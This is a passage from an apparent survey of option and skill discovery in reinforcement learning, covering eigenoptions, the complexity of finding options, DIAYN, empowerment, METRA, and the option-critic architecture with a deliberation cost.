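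The next eigenvector is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5). It produces one option that goes from the middle to the nearer end and another that goes from either end to the middle. Later eigenvectors generally give shorter options, so a set of eigenoptions covers several distances.

### Learning the layout from experience

An agent that has no map can learn the same vectors from experience. The successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993, records how often the agent can expect to visit each state $s'$ after starting in $s$, with later visits discounted:

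$$\Psi(s,s') = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}[S_t = s'] \,\Big|\, S_0 = s\Big]$$

The agent can learn each entry as if it were a value, with a reward of 1 for being in $s'$. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall may have similar coordinates, but their rows in Ψ differ because it takes many steps to get from one to the other. If the agent in our corridor steps left or right at random and stays put when it hits an end wall, Ψ has the same eigenvectors as the Laplacian but in reverse order, so the long-distance ones have the largest eigenvalues.

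Machado and colleagues compared eigenoptions with covering options, which Jinnai and colleagues designed to shorten the time a random walk needs to visit every state. A covering option connects only the states with the lowest and highest values in the second eigenvector. In the corridor, it would start at one end and lead to the other. The method then adds this link to the graph, recalculates the eigenvector and repeats.

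Their main measure was diffusion time, the average number of random decisions needed to get from one state to another. An option counts as one decision however long it lasts. With only a few eigenoptions, the average diffusion time in the four rooms was much worse than with primitive actions alone, and the corridor shows why. An agent that steps left or right at random needs 12 decisions on average to get from the left-hand end to the right-hand end. Adding an option that runs to the left-hand end and is available everywhere else raises the average to 28, because the agent keeps choosing it and losing its progress. Adding the matching option for the right-hand end as well reduces the average to about 3.1.

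With enough options, eigenoptions gave lower diffusion times than the same number of covering options. Machado and colleagues then tested both kinds on ten tasks with random start and goal cells. The agent explored on 5% of its choices and could pick an option only then. Four eigenoptions were enough to speed up learning and didn't slow it in any task. Covering options did not help, probably because each is available in only one cell, so the agent can rarely use it.

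This success seems to conflict with the failure of Solway's corner agent, because the first four eigenoptions should also end in the grid's corners. The grid's two diagonals correspond to the first two useful eigenvectors. The results probably differed because the agents used the corners differently. Machado's agent learned values only for primitive actions, so a trip to a corner gave it experience but never became part of its route. Solway's agent had to learn when to choose its corner subroutines. A corner can therefore be a good sub-goal for gathering experience even if it is a poor one for reaching the goal.

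These options came from a complete map of the grid. When the agent instead estimated the successor representation from its own experience, eigenoptions were still useful, but covering options made the average diffusion time much longer in that case. Machado and colleagues also leave open how many eigenoptions an agent should keep. A grid can have up to twice as many eigenoptions as states.

### How hard it is to find the best set

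Jinnai and colleagues found the optimal options for a small grid by trying every combination, which quickly becomes impractical. They proved that it is NP-hard to find the smallest set of point options that lets a planner finish within a given number of sweeps, or to find the set of a given size that minimises the number of sweeps. This means that no algorithm can solve every case of either problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

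The proof shows that a fast solution would also solve set cover, a well-known hard problem. Suppose we have the numbers 1 to 5 and the groups {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 5}, and want the fewest groups that together include every number. We build a state for each number and each group, and let the agent move from a number to any group containing it. Each group is two moves from the goal, so each number is three moves away.

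Suppose the planner may use only two sweeps. Without options, the group states get their correct values in time but the number states don't. If we add an option from a group to the goal, the group has its correct value after one sweep, and all of its numbers have theirs after two. Choosing the fewest options is then the same as choosing the fewest groups that together contain every number, and in this example we need both groups.

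Finding an approximate answer is hard too. When actions have deterministic outcomes, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor smaller than roughly log *n* of the best, where *n* is the size of the problem (again unless P = NP). Jinnai and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves about this factor. When outcomes are random, they show, under a slightly stronger assumption, that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better result than simply returning every candidate option. Adding the most helpful option at each step doesn't avoid the problem, since in one of their examples the best single option isn't part of the best pair.

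The theorem is about the worst case, so a rule could still work well in buildings, games or other environments with a regular structure, as betweenness does in the four rooms, where its results are near-optimal. The theorem also concerns planning with accurate option models given in advance, so it doesn't establish how hard it is to find options that help an agent explore or learn.

For a single task, finding the best options can be harder than solving the problem they were meant to simplify, because a planner can solve an ordinary MDP in polynomial time. Even the approximation algorithms take more computation than solving the MDP, and Jinnai and colleagues recommend them as a benchmark for other methods. Reusing options across tasks could justify the extra computation, but Jinnai and colleagues also proved that minimising the average number of sweeps over a distribution of tasks is NP-hard.

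### An optimal hierarchy, and what people choose

Solway and colleagues defined the best hierarchy as the one that makes it easiest to discover the right behaviour for a set of tasks. For each candidate set of options, they calculated what share of all the possible ways to fill in the agent's policies would produce the best behaviour on all the tasks. The best hierarchy maximises this share, which is known in Bayesian statistics as the model evidence.

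For example, suppose ten tasks share a stretch of four states, and each state has three possible moves. Without options, the agent has to get 40 separate choices right, and the chance of doing so at random is 1 in 3⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁹. With an option for the stretch, it has to get the four moves right only once. Each task then requires it to select the option at the start of the stretch, from four choices instead of three. The chance rises to 1 in (3⁴ × 4¹⁰), or about 1 in 85 million. An option that none of the tasks needs lowers the chance, because it adds a choice wherever it is available without reducing the number of choices the agent has to get right.

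The same hierarchy also gives the shortest description of the behaviour, because an agent can store each shared sequence of actions just once. In the rooms example, the best division found separates the rooms at the doorways. The calculation uses the solutions to all the tasks, so we can use it to work out which hierarchy would have been best, but an agent couldn't use it to find that hierarchy.

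Four experiments tested whether people choose sub-goals that fit this account. In the first, 40 people learned which of ten locations in an imaginary town were neighbours, without seeing a map. They then chose where to put a bus stop, which they could travel to from anywhere during later deliveries. After adjustment for chance, they put it at one of the two bottleneck locations 4.4 times as often as elsewhere, although every location had three neighbours.

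The next two experiments did not mention a bus stop. Ten people who could list the locations on a route in any order tended to name the bottleneck first. Another 21 were quicker to confirm that a location was on a route when it was the bottleneck. In the last experiment, 35 people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. When two solutions were equally short, 17 people mostly chose the one that crossed fewer of the predicted boundaries, and seven mostly chose the other.

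Most theories predict the same sub-goals in graphs with an obvious bottleneck, so these experiments couldn't distinguish between them. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023), Correa, Ho and colleagues therefore tested 806 people on 30 eight-state graphs with more varied structures. Their theory scores a set of sub-goals by the length of the resulting route plus the time a search algorithm takes to find it. It predicted people's choices of sub-goals better than Solway's account, and simple betweenness predicted them better still. The evidence comes mostly from sub-goals that people reported, and the instructions had suggested that setting sub-goals might help.

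Correa and colleagues also showed that whether a sub-goal is good depends on the planner. In an open grid, aiming first for the midpoint of the route reduced the work for two systematic search algorithms but increased it for a random walk, which could otherwise have reached the goal without passing through the midpoint.

### Sub-goals that ignore most of the state

In the four rooms, a state is just a cell, so reaching a doorway means reaching a single state. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the state includes the whole screen. A sub-goal of recreating a particular screen requires the character to stand in the right place with the same number of lives and the enemies in the same positions. With 3 possible numbers of lives and 20 enemy positions, an agent would need 60 such sub-goals to represent "stand by the door".

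Bagaria and colleagues argue that most discovery methods have this fault, which they call state-reaching. It produces options that rarely apply and are hard to learn, and the agent keeps accumulating them. Their method, published in September 2026, is designed to identify which part of the screen matters.

The method begins when the agent reaches a state that is much more novel than usual. It compares this state with less novel ones from the same run to find which features account for the difference. In two simpler games, it replaces one feature at a time with its earlier value. For example, if resetting a key to its old position makes the novelty fall sharply, the key is relevant. The new sub-goal consists only of the relevant features, and the agent ignores everything else when it checks whether it has succeeded.

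Replacing one feature at a time works badly when features matter in combination, so for *Montezuma's Revenge* the researchers approximate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which we could add the features. Suppose a sword alone adds 1 to the novelty, nearby skulls alone add 2, and the two together add 5. The sword contributes 1 if we add it first and 3 if we add it second, for an average of 2. The skulls contribute 2 or 4, for an average of 3. One sub-goal the agent found was to be near the skulls with the sword, a state that comes just before a reward in the game.

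The method had the best final score in all three games. The comparisons included an agent that used the same discovery procedure but tested for a match of the entire image. That agent may have done badly partly because it seldom reached its sub-goals and so had fewer chances to discover new ones. To check, the researchers gave both agents the same fixed set of novel states from *Montezuma's Revenge* and turned discovery off. The agent that matched whole images scored 0, and the one that matched selected features scored about 1,100. (The key and the first door together are worth 400.)

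This is good evidence that what a sub-goal leaves out can matter as much as which state it comes from. But the whole-image test was very strict, so we can't tell from this result how the method would compare with a looser measure of similarity. Some of the discovered sub-goals were useless, such as those that depended on the position of a moving enemy the agent couldn't control. The number of options grew quickly at first and began to level off at around 200.

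### Sub-goals from language models and code

A language model is trained on a lot of text about keys, doors and deliveries, so it may be able to suggest sub-goals without exploring. AgentOWL used one to propose an intermediate goal when its existing options weren't good enough. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses one to name options so that an agent can find and reuse them in another task.

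In Yao and colleagues' office environment, four yes-or-no facts describe the situation: whether the agent has coffee, has mail, has delivered coffee and has delivered mail. The agent explores at random until one of these facts changes, then creates an option for that change. If the agent goes from having coffee to having delivered it, a language model labels the option as taking coffee to the office. Once the option succeeds often enough, the agent stores it under that label. They report that the method made learning more efficient and helped skills transfer between tasks, both in the office and in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

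The researchers supplied the four facts that largely determine which sub-goals are possible, as well as the function that reads these facts from the environment. The prompt also restricts the language model to a short list of labels. The model's main contribution is to recognise when two changes mean the same thing.

A person can also write the options as programs. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) built 78 skills in Python for NetHack, a dungeon game that can last tens of thousands of turns. The skills include exploring, fighting and leaving a shop. Each skill runs until it finishes or something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health. A language model then chooses the next one.

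The researchers tested 14 language models without any further training.

| Average over 14 models | Primitive actions | Skills only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress through the game | 0.69% | 1.98% | 1.88% |
| Cost per episode | $4.35 | $0.59 | $1.36 |

With GPT-5, the strongest model tested, agents reached the fourth level of the dungeon in 84% of episodes using skills and 3% using primitive actions. Skills also helped when the researchers trained two smaller models by reinforcement learning. The average gain in dungeon level was 7.2 times as large with skills alone as with primitive actions, and 8.6 times as large with both. Each agent got the same number of training updates, but one skill can cover many game actions, so the agents with skills also saw more of the game.

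Cupiał and colleagues measured how useful a good library of human-written skills is. When they removed some of the skills, agents that could fall back on primitive actions generally lost less than agents that couldn't. The results show how much an agent can gain from suitable options, and a discovery method would have to match that gain.

### How much a designer still supplies

Bottleneck and spectral rules discover sub-goals without anyone listing the doorways or corners, but they start from a set of states that someone has already described well. A grid cell records only the agent's position, so the same state recurs often enough to form a useful graph, whereas a camera image almost never recurs exactly. Bagaria and colleagues address this problem by learning which features matter, but a pretrained segmentation model first divides the screen into candidate features. They acknowledge that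 this model favours objects, so the agent may miss a sub-goal that doesn't correspond to one.

The graph methods also risk being circular, because an agent must explore to build the map it uses to guide exploration. Machado and colleagues address this by alternating between exploring and mapping. In their pinball simulation, a random walk at first struggled to get through some narrow passages. The first discovered option took the agent to the edge of the region it had visited, and random moves from there reached places it had hardly ever seen. A second round produced an option based on the larger region. No person chose either destination, so this is a clearer case of discovery than a calculation on a finished map.

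People contribute to a language model's sub-goals through its training text as well as the prompt. Relying on this input could be worthwhile in an office or a game with keys and doors, where ordinary knowledge applies. It should help less in an environment that people haven't written about, or whose important events have no common name.

Discovery also takes effort, which Klissarov and colleagues argue should be weighed against its benefits. If an agent spends a million steps finding options that save 50,000 steps on each later task, it needs 20 tasks to recover those steps. Many of the favourable results above leave out the effort of discovery. Jinnai and colleagues gave the planner its option models, Machado and colleagues computed the options for their ten tasks in advance, and the NetHack figures include running the language models but not writing the skills. The main experiments by Bagaria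 and colleagues do count discovery, because their agent found its sub-goals in the same training run in which it learned to play.

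## Skills learned without any task

Bottleneck and spectral rules select a state or a direction, and the agent then learns an option for it. In another family of methods, the agent practises several options without a task reward or a list of places to reach. It earns an intrinsic reward when an observer could tell, from the states it visits, which option it is following. These options, or skills, are simpler than the hallway options because they can start anywhere and run for a whole episode or a fixed number of steps.

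### Rewarding recognisable behaviour

Mutual information measures how much observing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another. If Z is the label of the skill in use and S is a state the agent visits while following it, their mutual information is

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S)$$

The entropy $H(Z)$ is our uncertainty about the label before we see the state, and $H(Z \mid S)$ is our average uncertainty after we see it. With four equally likely skills, $H(Z)$ is log 4 ≈ 1.39, using natural logarithms. If the skills never visit the same cell, we can identify a robot's skill from its position, and the mutual information is 1.39. The mutual information is 0 if all four visit the same cells equally often, because we then learn nothing about the skill from the position.

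Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, built a training method on this quantity and named it DIAYN, after the title. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill label $z$ at random. The policy receives the label as an extra input and follows that skill until the episode ends. A classifier looks at each state and estimates $q(z \mid s)$, the probability that the agent is following skill $z$. The classifier learns to recover the true label, while the policy learns from the reward

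$$r = \log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)$$

Here $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing the label, which is 0.25 for four equally likely skills. If the classifier gives the true label a probability of 0.9, the agent earns log 0.9 − log 0.25 ≈ 1.28. A probability of 0.25 is no better than guessing and earns 0. At 0.1, another skill is more likely and the agent loses 0.92. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information.

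Training the policy and the classifier together amplifies small differences between skills. If one skill happens to spend slightly more time on the left, the classifier can learn this, and the policy then gets more reward for going left under that label. Eysenbach and colleagues calculated that in grid worlds the best solution divides the cells evenly among the skills, with each skill spending equal time in all of its cells, but these divisions need not match rooms.

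DIAYN also gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly. Eysenbach and colleagues recognised that two skills can be distinguished even if the states they visit differ only slightly. The bonus should push skills further apart, because a skill that acts randomly will stray into states visited by other skills unless it keeps well away from them.

"Diversity Is All You Need" kept every skill label equally likely throughout training. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, learned how often to use each label. On the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, it soon used only a handful of labels, because the more distinctive skills got more practice and the others had little chance to improve.

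Without any task reward, a simulated half-cheetah trained with DIAYN learned to run forwards and backwards, do flips and fall over. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but never in a straight line. When training continued on a task reward, a policy that started from the best skill for that task improved faster than one that started from random weights. This comparison leaves out the experience the agent needed to learn the skills.

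Skills can still share some states. In one test, the agent started in a hallway that opened into a large room. All of its skills went down the hallway, even though the classifier could not tell them apart there, and they earned more reward once they separated in the room.

### Empowerment

DIAYN is related to an older measure called empowerment, which Klyubin and co-workers introduced in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors detect later. Channel capacity is the highest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

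$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

If moves always succeed, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, which matches the plain-language interpretation in *Efficient Empowerment* (2015). On open floor, one move can take the robot to four cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave it where it is, so there are only three possible results and its empowerment is 1.58 bits. A robot sealed in a single cell has an empowerment of 0. With two moves on open floor, the robot can end in nine cells, which gives 3.17 bits.

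Empowerment scores a state by what the agent could do from there, even if it never does any of it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) describes the maximising policy as a way to score the state, not a prediction of behaviour, and notes that the formula contains no goal. An agent seeking empowerment would prefer open floor to a corner because it can reach more places from there, even if it has no use for them.

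Eysenbach and colleagues interpret DIAYN as maximising the empowerment of an agent whose actions are skills. Four skills with reliably different results give such an agent four distinct choices. A designer still has to decide which differences between results count. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), a "sensor" selects the parts of the future state that the agent seeks to control. DIAYN's classifier plays a similar role because it can separate skills only by the features it receives.

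### Adding distance in time

Mutual information depends on whether an observer can tell skills apart, but not on how far apart they are. Suppose each of four skills takes the robot to a different cell next to its starting point and keeps it there. A perfect classifier would identify every skill, and each skill would earn the maximum of 1.39 per step. Skills that led to the four corners of the building could not earn more. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) observes that small but easily detectable differences may satisfy the objective, and *COLLIE* (2026) warns that the objective can produce static behaviours. DIAYN's bonus for randomness discourages such skills but doesn't rule them out.

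Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, made distance part of the objective. They measure the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps needed to get from one to the other. A network φ maps each state to a point in a small latent space, and a constraint prevents any single step from moving that point by more than 1:

$$\lVert \phi(s') - \phi(s) \rVert \le 1$$

Each skill is a direction $z$ in this space, and the agent earns a reward for moving in that direction:

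$$r = \big(\phi(s') - \phi(s)\big)^\top z$$

If $z$ is (1, 0), a step that moves the point by (0.8, 0.6) earns a reward of 0.8, and a step that leaves it in place earns 0. This reward resembles an eigenoption's, but uses a learned map instead of the eigenvector. Without discounting, the rewards over a run add up to the net distance the point has moved in direction $z$. This total can't exceed the number of steps needed to get from the first state to the last. A skill that goes to a neighbouring cell and stays there can therefore earn at most 1, while one that reaches a corner ten steps away can earn up to 10.

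Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. The ant and the half-cheetah received their positions and joint angles directly, while a four-legged robot, a humanoid and a kitchen robot had to learn from small camera images. METRA's skills covered the most ground in most of the environments. It was the only method that learned to move around in the image-based four-legged and humanoid environments. (The floors were coloured so that these robots could work out where they were.)

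The researchers then froze the skills and trained a higher-level controller to choose among them. METRA's skills gave the best or nearly the best results on five tasks. The agent could also head for a goal state without further training, by choosing the skill whose direction pointed from its current position in the latent space to the goal's. METRA did better than the three other methods compared on all five goal-reaching tasks.

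One weakness is that distance in METRA's latent space is the same in both directions. If jumping off a ledge takes one step and climbing back takes 20, the two states can be at most 1 apart in that space. METRA may then undervalue a skill for climbing back up.

Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, disputed that METRA's success requires abandoning mutual information. They showed that METRA's map φ approximately maximises a lower bound on mutual information, and that its reward for the policy omits the term of this bound that discourages exploration. A simpler method based on this analysis performed about as well as METRA. When they restored the missing term, their method failed to discover skills for the ant. Mutual information can therefore be used to learn the map, but using it unchanged as the reward was not enough.

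### Limits of going far

Park, Cho and colleagues (2025) argue in *Periodic Skill Discovery* that earlier methods learn "where" to go but not "how" to behave, and that METRA, which rewards distance, strongly favours fast movement. Their method maps states onto a circle and rewards the agent for moving round it at a steady pace. A larger circle corresponds to a slower rhythm. With one setting, the ant repeated its movement about every 40 steps.

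The periodic skills were tested by training a controller to get the half-cheetah over hurdles. Its average return was 3.8 with these skills and 1.9 with METRA's, although results varied a lot between runs. All the methods also received a reward for moving forward, so this was not a test of entirely unsupervised skills.

The DIAYN and METRA objectives are less effective for more complex bodies. In *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, Rho, Trinh and colleagues (2025) used a simulated humanoid with 69 action dimensions, and neither objective taught it meaningful skills. Under METRA, its arms, legs and head moved independently and roughly at random. Most of the ways such a body can move are distinguishable but useless.

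One method starts with 20 recorded human movements. It first assigns each movement its own direction in the latent space, then uses the DIAYN reward both to imitate the recordings and to discover variations. From a single recording of a sidestep to the right, the humanoid learned to sidestep in many directions. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery* uses competitive games to guide learning. Recordings and games make useful skills more likely, but they also give the designer more influence over which skills appear.

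*UpSkill* (2026) adapts mutual-information skill learning to language models to make their responses more varied. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) introduces Wayfarer, a system that learns options while playing the game rather than in a separate stage beforehand, so the task influences the experience it learns them from.

### What mutual-information skills can and cannot cover

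*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) works out the limits of even a perfect mutual-information learner. It describes each policy by the share of time the policy spends in each state, with later visits discounted. Each policy is then a point in a space with one dimension per state, and the points that policies can achieve form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners.

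If the reward depends only on the state, the value of each point is the average reward over that mixture of states. For any such reward function, some corner has the highest value, and every corner is best for some reward function. An agent with a policy for every corner would therefore have an optimal policy for any reward of this kind.

Mutual information is the average difference between each skill's distribution of states and the distribution for all the skills together:

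$$I(S;Z) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho(s \mid z)\,\Vert\,\rho(s)\big)\big]$$

Here ρ is a distribution over states, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one distribution differs from another. For example, suppose a robot can divide its time among three states in any way. The best set of skills has one skill for staying in each state. The combined distribution is 1/3 for each state, and every skill has a divergence of log 3 ≈ 1.10 from it. A policy that divides its time equally between two of the states has a divergence of only log 1.5 ≈ 0.41, so the learner would not use it.

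Eysenbach and colleagues proved that the skills always lie at corners of the polytope, so each one is optimal for some reward function. But the number of different skills can't exceed the number of states unless several corners are at exactly the same divergence from the average. With ten states and four actions, the polytope can have up to 4¹⁰ corners, or about a million, but the learner finds at most ten skills, and adding more labels would only produce duplicates. The learner may find even fewer. One of their examples has three states and only two skills. So the skills generally do not include an optimal policy for every task.

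Their main theorem gives a more positive result about the skills' combined distribution. Suppose an agent starts from a distribution ρ, learns of a reward $r$, and moves to a new distribution ρ\*. Its cost is the reward it still misses plus the divergence it has to cross:

$$\max_{\rho^+}\mathbb{E}_{\rho^+}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\rho^*}[r] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^*\,\Vert\,\rho)$$

The first term is the best average reward available. If the agent chooses ρ\* to minimise this cost and an adversary chooses the reward, the best starting point is the combined distribution of the mutual-information skills. In the three-state example, the cost of moving from equal thirds to any single state is at most 1.10. If the agent started with half its time in one state and a quarter in each of the others, the cost of moving to one of the less common states could be log 4 ≈ 1.39.

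This result assumes that the agent can adjust its distribution of states directly and exactly, whereas a real agent has to adjust a policy and gather experience to find out what changes. The analysis also assumes a finite set of states, rewards that depend only on the state, and skills that don't interfere with one another by sharing a limited network. It covers only mutual information and leaves out DIAYN's bonus for random actions. The theorem therefore supports using the skills as a starting point, but does not guarantee that training from them will be fast.

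### A single goal without intermediate steps

Skills can also appear when an agent, unlike one trained with DIAYN, has a task but gets no feedback on its progress. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave an agent one observation of the desired result, such as a block in the left-hand bin, but no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals.

The agent learned a score for how likely a state $s_f$ is to follow an action $a$ in state $s$:

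$$C(s,a,s_f) = \phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_f)$$

Here φ and ψ are networks that turn their inputs into vectors. Training raises the score for states that followed the action and lowers it for states drawn from other experience. The policy learns to choose actions that score highly for a given goal. Training uses many goals taken from past experience, but the policy always pursues the one hard goal when gathering new experience.

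Three of the tasks used a simulated robot arm, and the fourth was a spiral maze. A random policy never succeeded in 600,000 attempts at each arm task or 400,000 at the maze. The agent first put the lid on a box after an average of 3,197 attempts, reached the end of the maze after 11,724, and put a peg in a hole after 15,895. It also did better than a version trained on easy, medium and hard goals that people had designed.

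On the arm tasks, the agent learned to move its hand, then to push the object, and later to pick it up and move it, all before its first success. It also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as punching the lid over. The solutions differed between runs. In one, the arm pushed the block against the wall and flicked it into the other bin, and in another it lifted the block and dropped it in. The researchers identified these skills by watching the arm at successive stages of training.

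Liu and colleagues said they did not understand why the method worked. It became ineffective when a single network that took the state, action and goal together replaced the two vectors, so how the agent represented states seemed to matter.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. Under an assumption about how training aligns the vectors, they proved that the policy acts as if it received a reward for visiting states whose vectors resemble the goal's:

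$$r(s) = \psi(s)^\top \psi(g)$$

At first, all states have similar vectors, so they all resemble the goal. When the agent explores a region without finding the goal, training makes the vectors there less similar to the goal's, and unexplored regions become more attractive by comparison. Once the agent reaches the goal, similarity rises along the path it took, and the agent starts to repeat that path.

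A version that stored a vector for each state instead of using a neural network also explored well. When the researchers replaced the vectors with a table of separate similarity scores, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. This suggests that the compact vectors are important, not the neural network itself.

The researchers also tested the explanation by changing the vectors. In a four-room maze, they gave a patch of floor the same vector as the goal. The agent often visited the patch, even detouring to it on runs when it reached the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, the agent avoided that room and took another route. These interventions are stronger evidence than observation alone, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour changed as predicted.

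The agent detoured to the patch because the patch resembled the goal in the agent's internal representation, not because it was on the way. The arm may have learned to lift the block for a similar reason, or because lifting helped it place the block. Bastankhah and colleagues experimented on mazes and the Tower of Hanoi, so they did not test which explanation applies to the arm.

### Does a distinguishable skill have a sub-goal?

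A sub-goal is an outcome that an option is trained or selected to bring about. We can compare three skills to see whether being recognisable is enough for a skill to have a sub-goal. One goes to a corner ten steps away and stays there, one runs in a circle, and one stands still. Suppose there are four equally likely skills, and the classifier gives the correct skill a probability of 0.9 whenever the robot is in that skill's usual states.

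| Skill | DIAYN reward per step in its usual states | Largest METRA total |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to a corner ten steps away | 1.28 | 10 |
| Runs in a circle | 1.28 | 0 after each full lap |
| Stands still | 1.28 | 0 |

The corner is the easiest case. Once the classifier has settled, DIAYN gives a high reward in the corner and a lower one elsewhere, much like the reward for reaching a hallway. For one common kind of classifier, Park, Cho and colleagues note that the reward becomes minus a squared distance in latent space:

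$$r = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert z - \mu(s) \rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

Here μ(s) is the classifier's best estimate of the label, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. The label then acts as a target position, as in Nachum and colleagues' goal-conditioned policy for the ant.

The argument against calling the corner a sub-goal is that nothing in the training specified it. In DIAYN, the skill's label had no meaning at first, and the skill would have learned to go somewhere else if another skill had occupied the corner. METRA's reward only favours going as far as possible in one direction, so the robot might go past the corner if we extended the building and continued training. The corner is a reasonable description of the sub-goal of a finished DIAYN skill, but for METRA "go as far as possible this way" is more accurate.

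Running in a circle has no final state, so the skill has no sub-goal if a sub-goal must be a state to reach. But an outcome can also be a pattern over time, and periodic skill discovery trains for such patterns by rewarding the agent for repeating its movements at a set rate. DIAYN's reward is less specific. If its classifier receives only the robot's position, it can't distinguish clockwise from anticlockwise laps, or running round the circle from wandering back and forth along it. Training then favours being on the circle, and the running may be incidental.

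A robot that stands still may be holding a particular position, or it may just not be moving. We can test this by pushing it a few cells away. If it returns, that suggests the skill maintains a position, which is a sub-goal even though the robot was already there. If it stays where we pushed it, the policy may simply be to not move, wherever the robot is. This test isn't conclusive, because a robot that was never pushed during training may not have learned how to return.

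A higher-level policy could also give the third skill a sub-goal by selecting it, as with the hand-written option that happened to reach a doorway. For example, if a door opens only after the robot waits in front of it for ten steps, the policy may select "stand still" to open the door.

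## Options learned directly from the task reward

Skills learned without a task may not suit the task an agent later faces. Researchers have also trained the whole agent on the task reward, letting useful options develop because they earn more of it. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a method for this that much later work builds on. The designer chooses the number of options but specifies no sub-goals and gives the options no rewards of their own. Any sub-goal an option comes to pursue, such as reaching a doorway, therefore emerges from training on the task.

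### Training policies and terminations by gradient

The option-critic has a policy and a termination condition for each option, and a policy over options that chooses among them. Every option can start in any state. A critic estimates the expected return from each option. Training then adjusts the parameters of the other components along the gradient of the expected return $J$, which is the direction that increases $J$ fastest.

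For the parameters θ of the option policies, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} = \sum_{s,o} d(s,o) \sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_o(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta}\, Q_U(s,o,a)$$

Here $d(s,o)$ measures how often the agent is in state $s$ while following option $o$, with later visits counting for less. $Q_U(s,o,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ while following $o$. An option's policy becomes more likely to choose actions that lead to more task reward, including reward the agent earns after the option has ended. By contrast, an option trained with a stopping value of 1 at a hallway learns to reach the hallway even if that doesn't help with the task.

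The gradient for termination depends on whether the agent would do better to continue or to choose again. Suppose the agent enters state $s'$ while following option $o$. Continuing is worth $Q(s',o)$. Choosing again is worth $V(s')$, the average value of the options that the policy over options might select. The difference is the option's advantage:

$$A(s',o) = Q(s',o) - V(s')$$

The value of arriving in $s'$ with option $o$ running, which intra-option learning also uses, can then be written as

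$$U(s',o) = Q(s',o) - \beta_o(s')\,A(s',o)$$

Raising the termination probability by 0.1 therefore changes this value by −0.1 times the advantage. Adding up such effects over all the agent's arrivals gives the gradient for the termination parameters ν:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \nu} = -\sum_{s',o} d'(s',o)\,\frac{\partial \beta_o(s')}{\partial \nu}\,A(s',o)$$

Here $d'(s',o)$ measures how often the agent arrives in $s'$ with option $o$ still running. The gradient makes the option less likely to end if continuing is better than choosing again, and more likely to end if continuing is worse. The policy over options can also follow a gradient, but in the experiments by Bacon and colleagues, it chose the option with the highest estimated value most of the time.

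The researchers first tested the method in the four rooms, with the goal in the east doorway. The agent learned about as quickly as agents that had only primitive actions. After 1,000 episodes, the goal moved to a random place in the lower-right room, and the agent with options recovered faster than the others. Its options were most likely to end near doorways, as we would expect if doorways had become sub-goals. However, this doesn't show that the options' policies led to the doorways, and the original goal was also in a doorway.

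The option-critic with eight options scored higher than the original DQN in three of four Atari games. In *Seaquest*, a submarine game, an agent with two options used one mainly to go up and the other to go down.

### Why learned options shrink

Bacon and colleagues noticed that the termination gradient tends to shorten options as training continues. To see why, suppose the policy over options always picks the option with the highest estimated value. $V(s')$ then equals that value, so the best option has an advantage of 0 and every other option has a negative one. The gradient can therefore only make an option more likely to end.

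Small errors are enough to cause this. Suppose two options are both worth 0.80 in some state. If the critic values the current option at 0.79 and the other at 0.81, the current option has an advantage of −0.02, and its termination probability rises. If the errors are reversed, its advantage is 0, and its termination probability stays the same. The errors don't cancel out, so the probability keeps rising over many updates.

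Harb and colleagues found that the options' termination probabilities in Atari games quickly rose to 100%, so every option lasted a single step. The task reward does not penalize this, because an agent that ends an option can immediately choose the same one again.

### Charging the agent for switching

Bacon and colleagues dealt with the problem in their Atari experiments by adding 0.01 to every advantage. Harb and colleagues justified such an adjustment on the grounds that choosing an option takes computation, which is limited for a real agent. They penalize the agent by a *deliberation cost*, η, whenever an option ends, so the termination gradient uses $A(s',o) + \eta$ in place of the advantage.

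For example, an advantage of −0.02 favours stopping, but adding a switching cost of 0.05 gives +0.03, which favours continuing. The agent now gives up an option only if another is better by more than 0.05. The switching cost also favours long options in general. An option that ends at every step is penalised 0.05 per step, while one with a 90% chance of continuing each time is penalised about 0.005 (with γ at 0.99).

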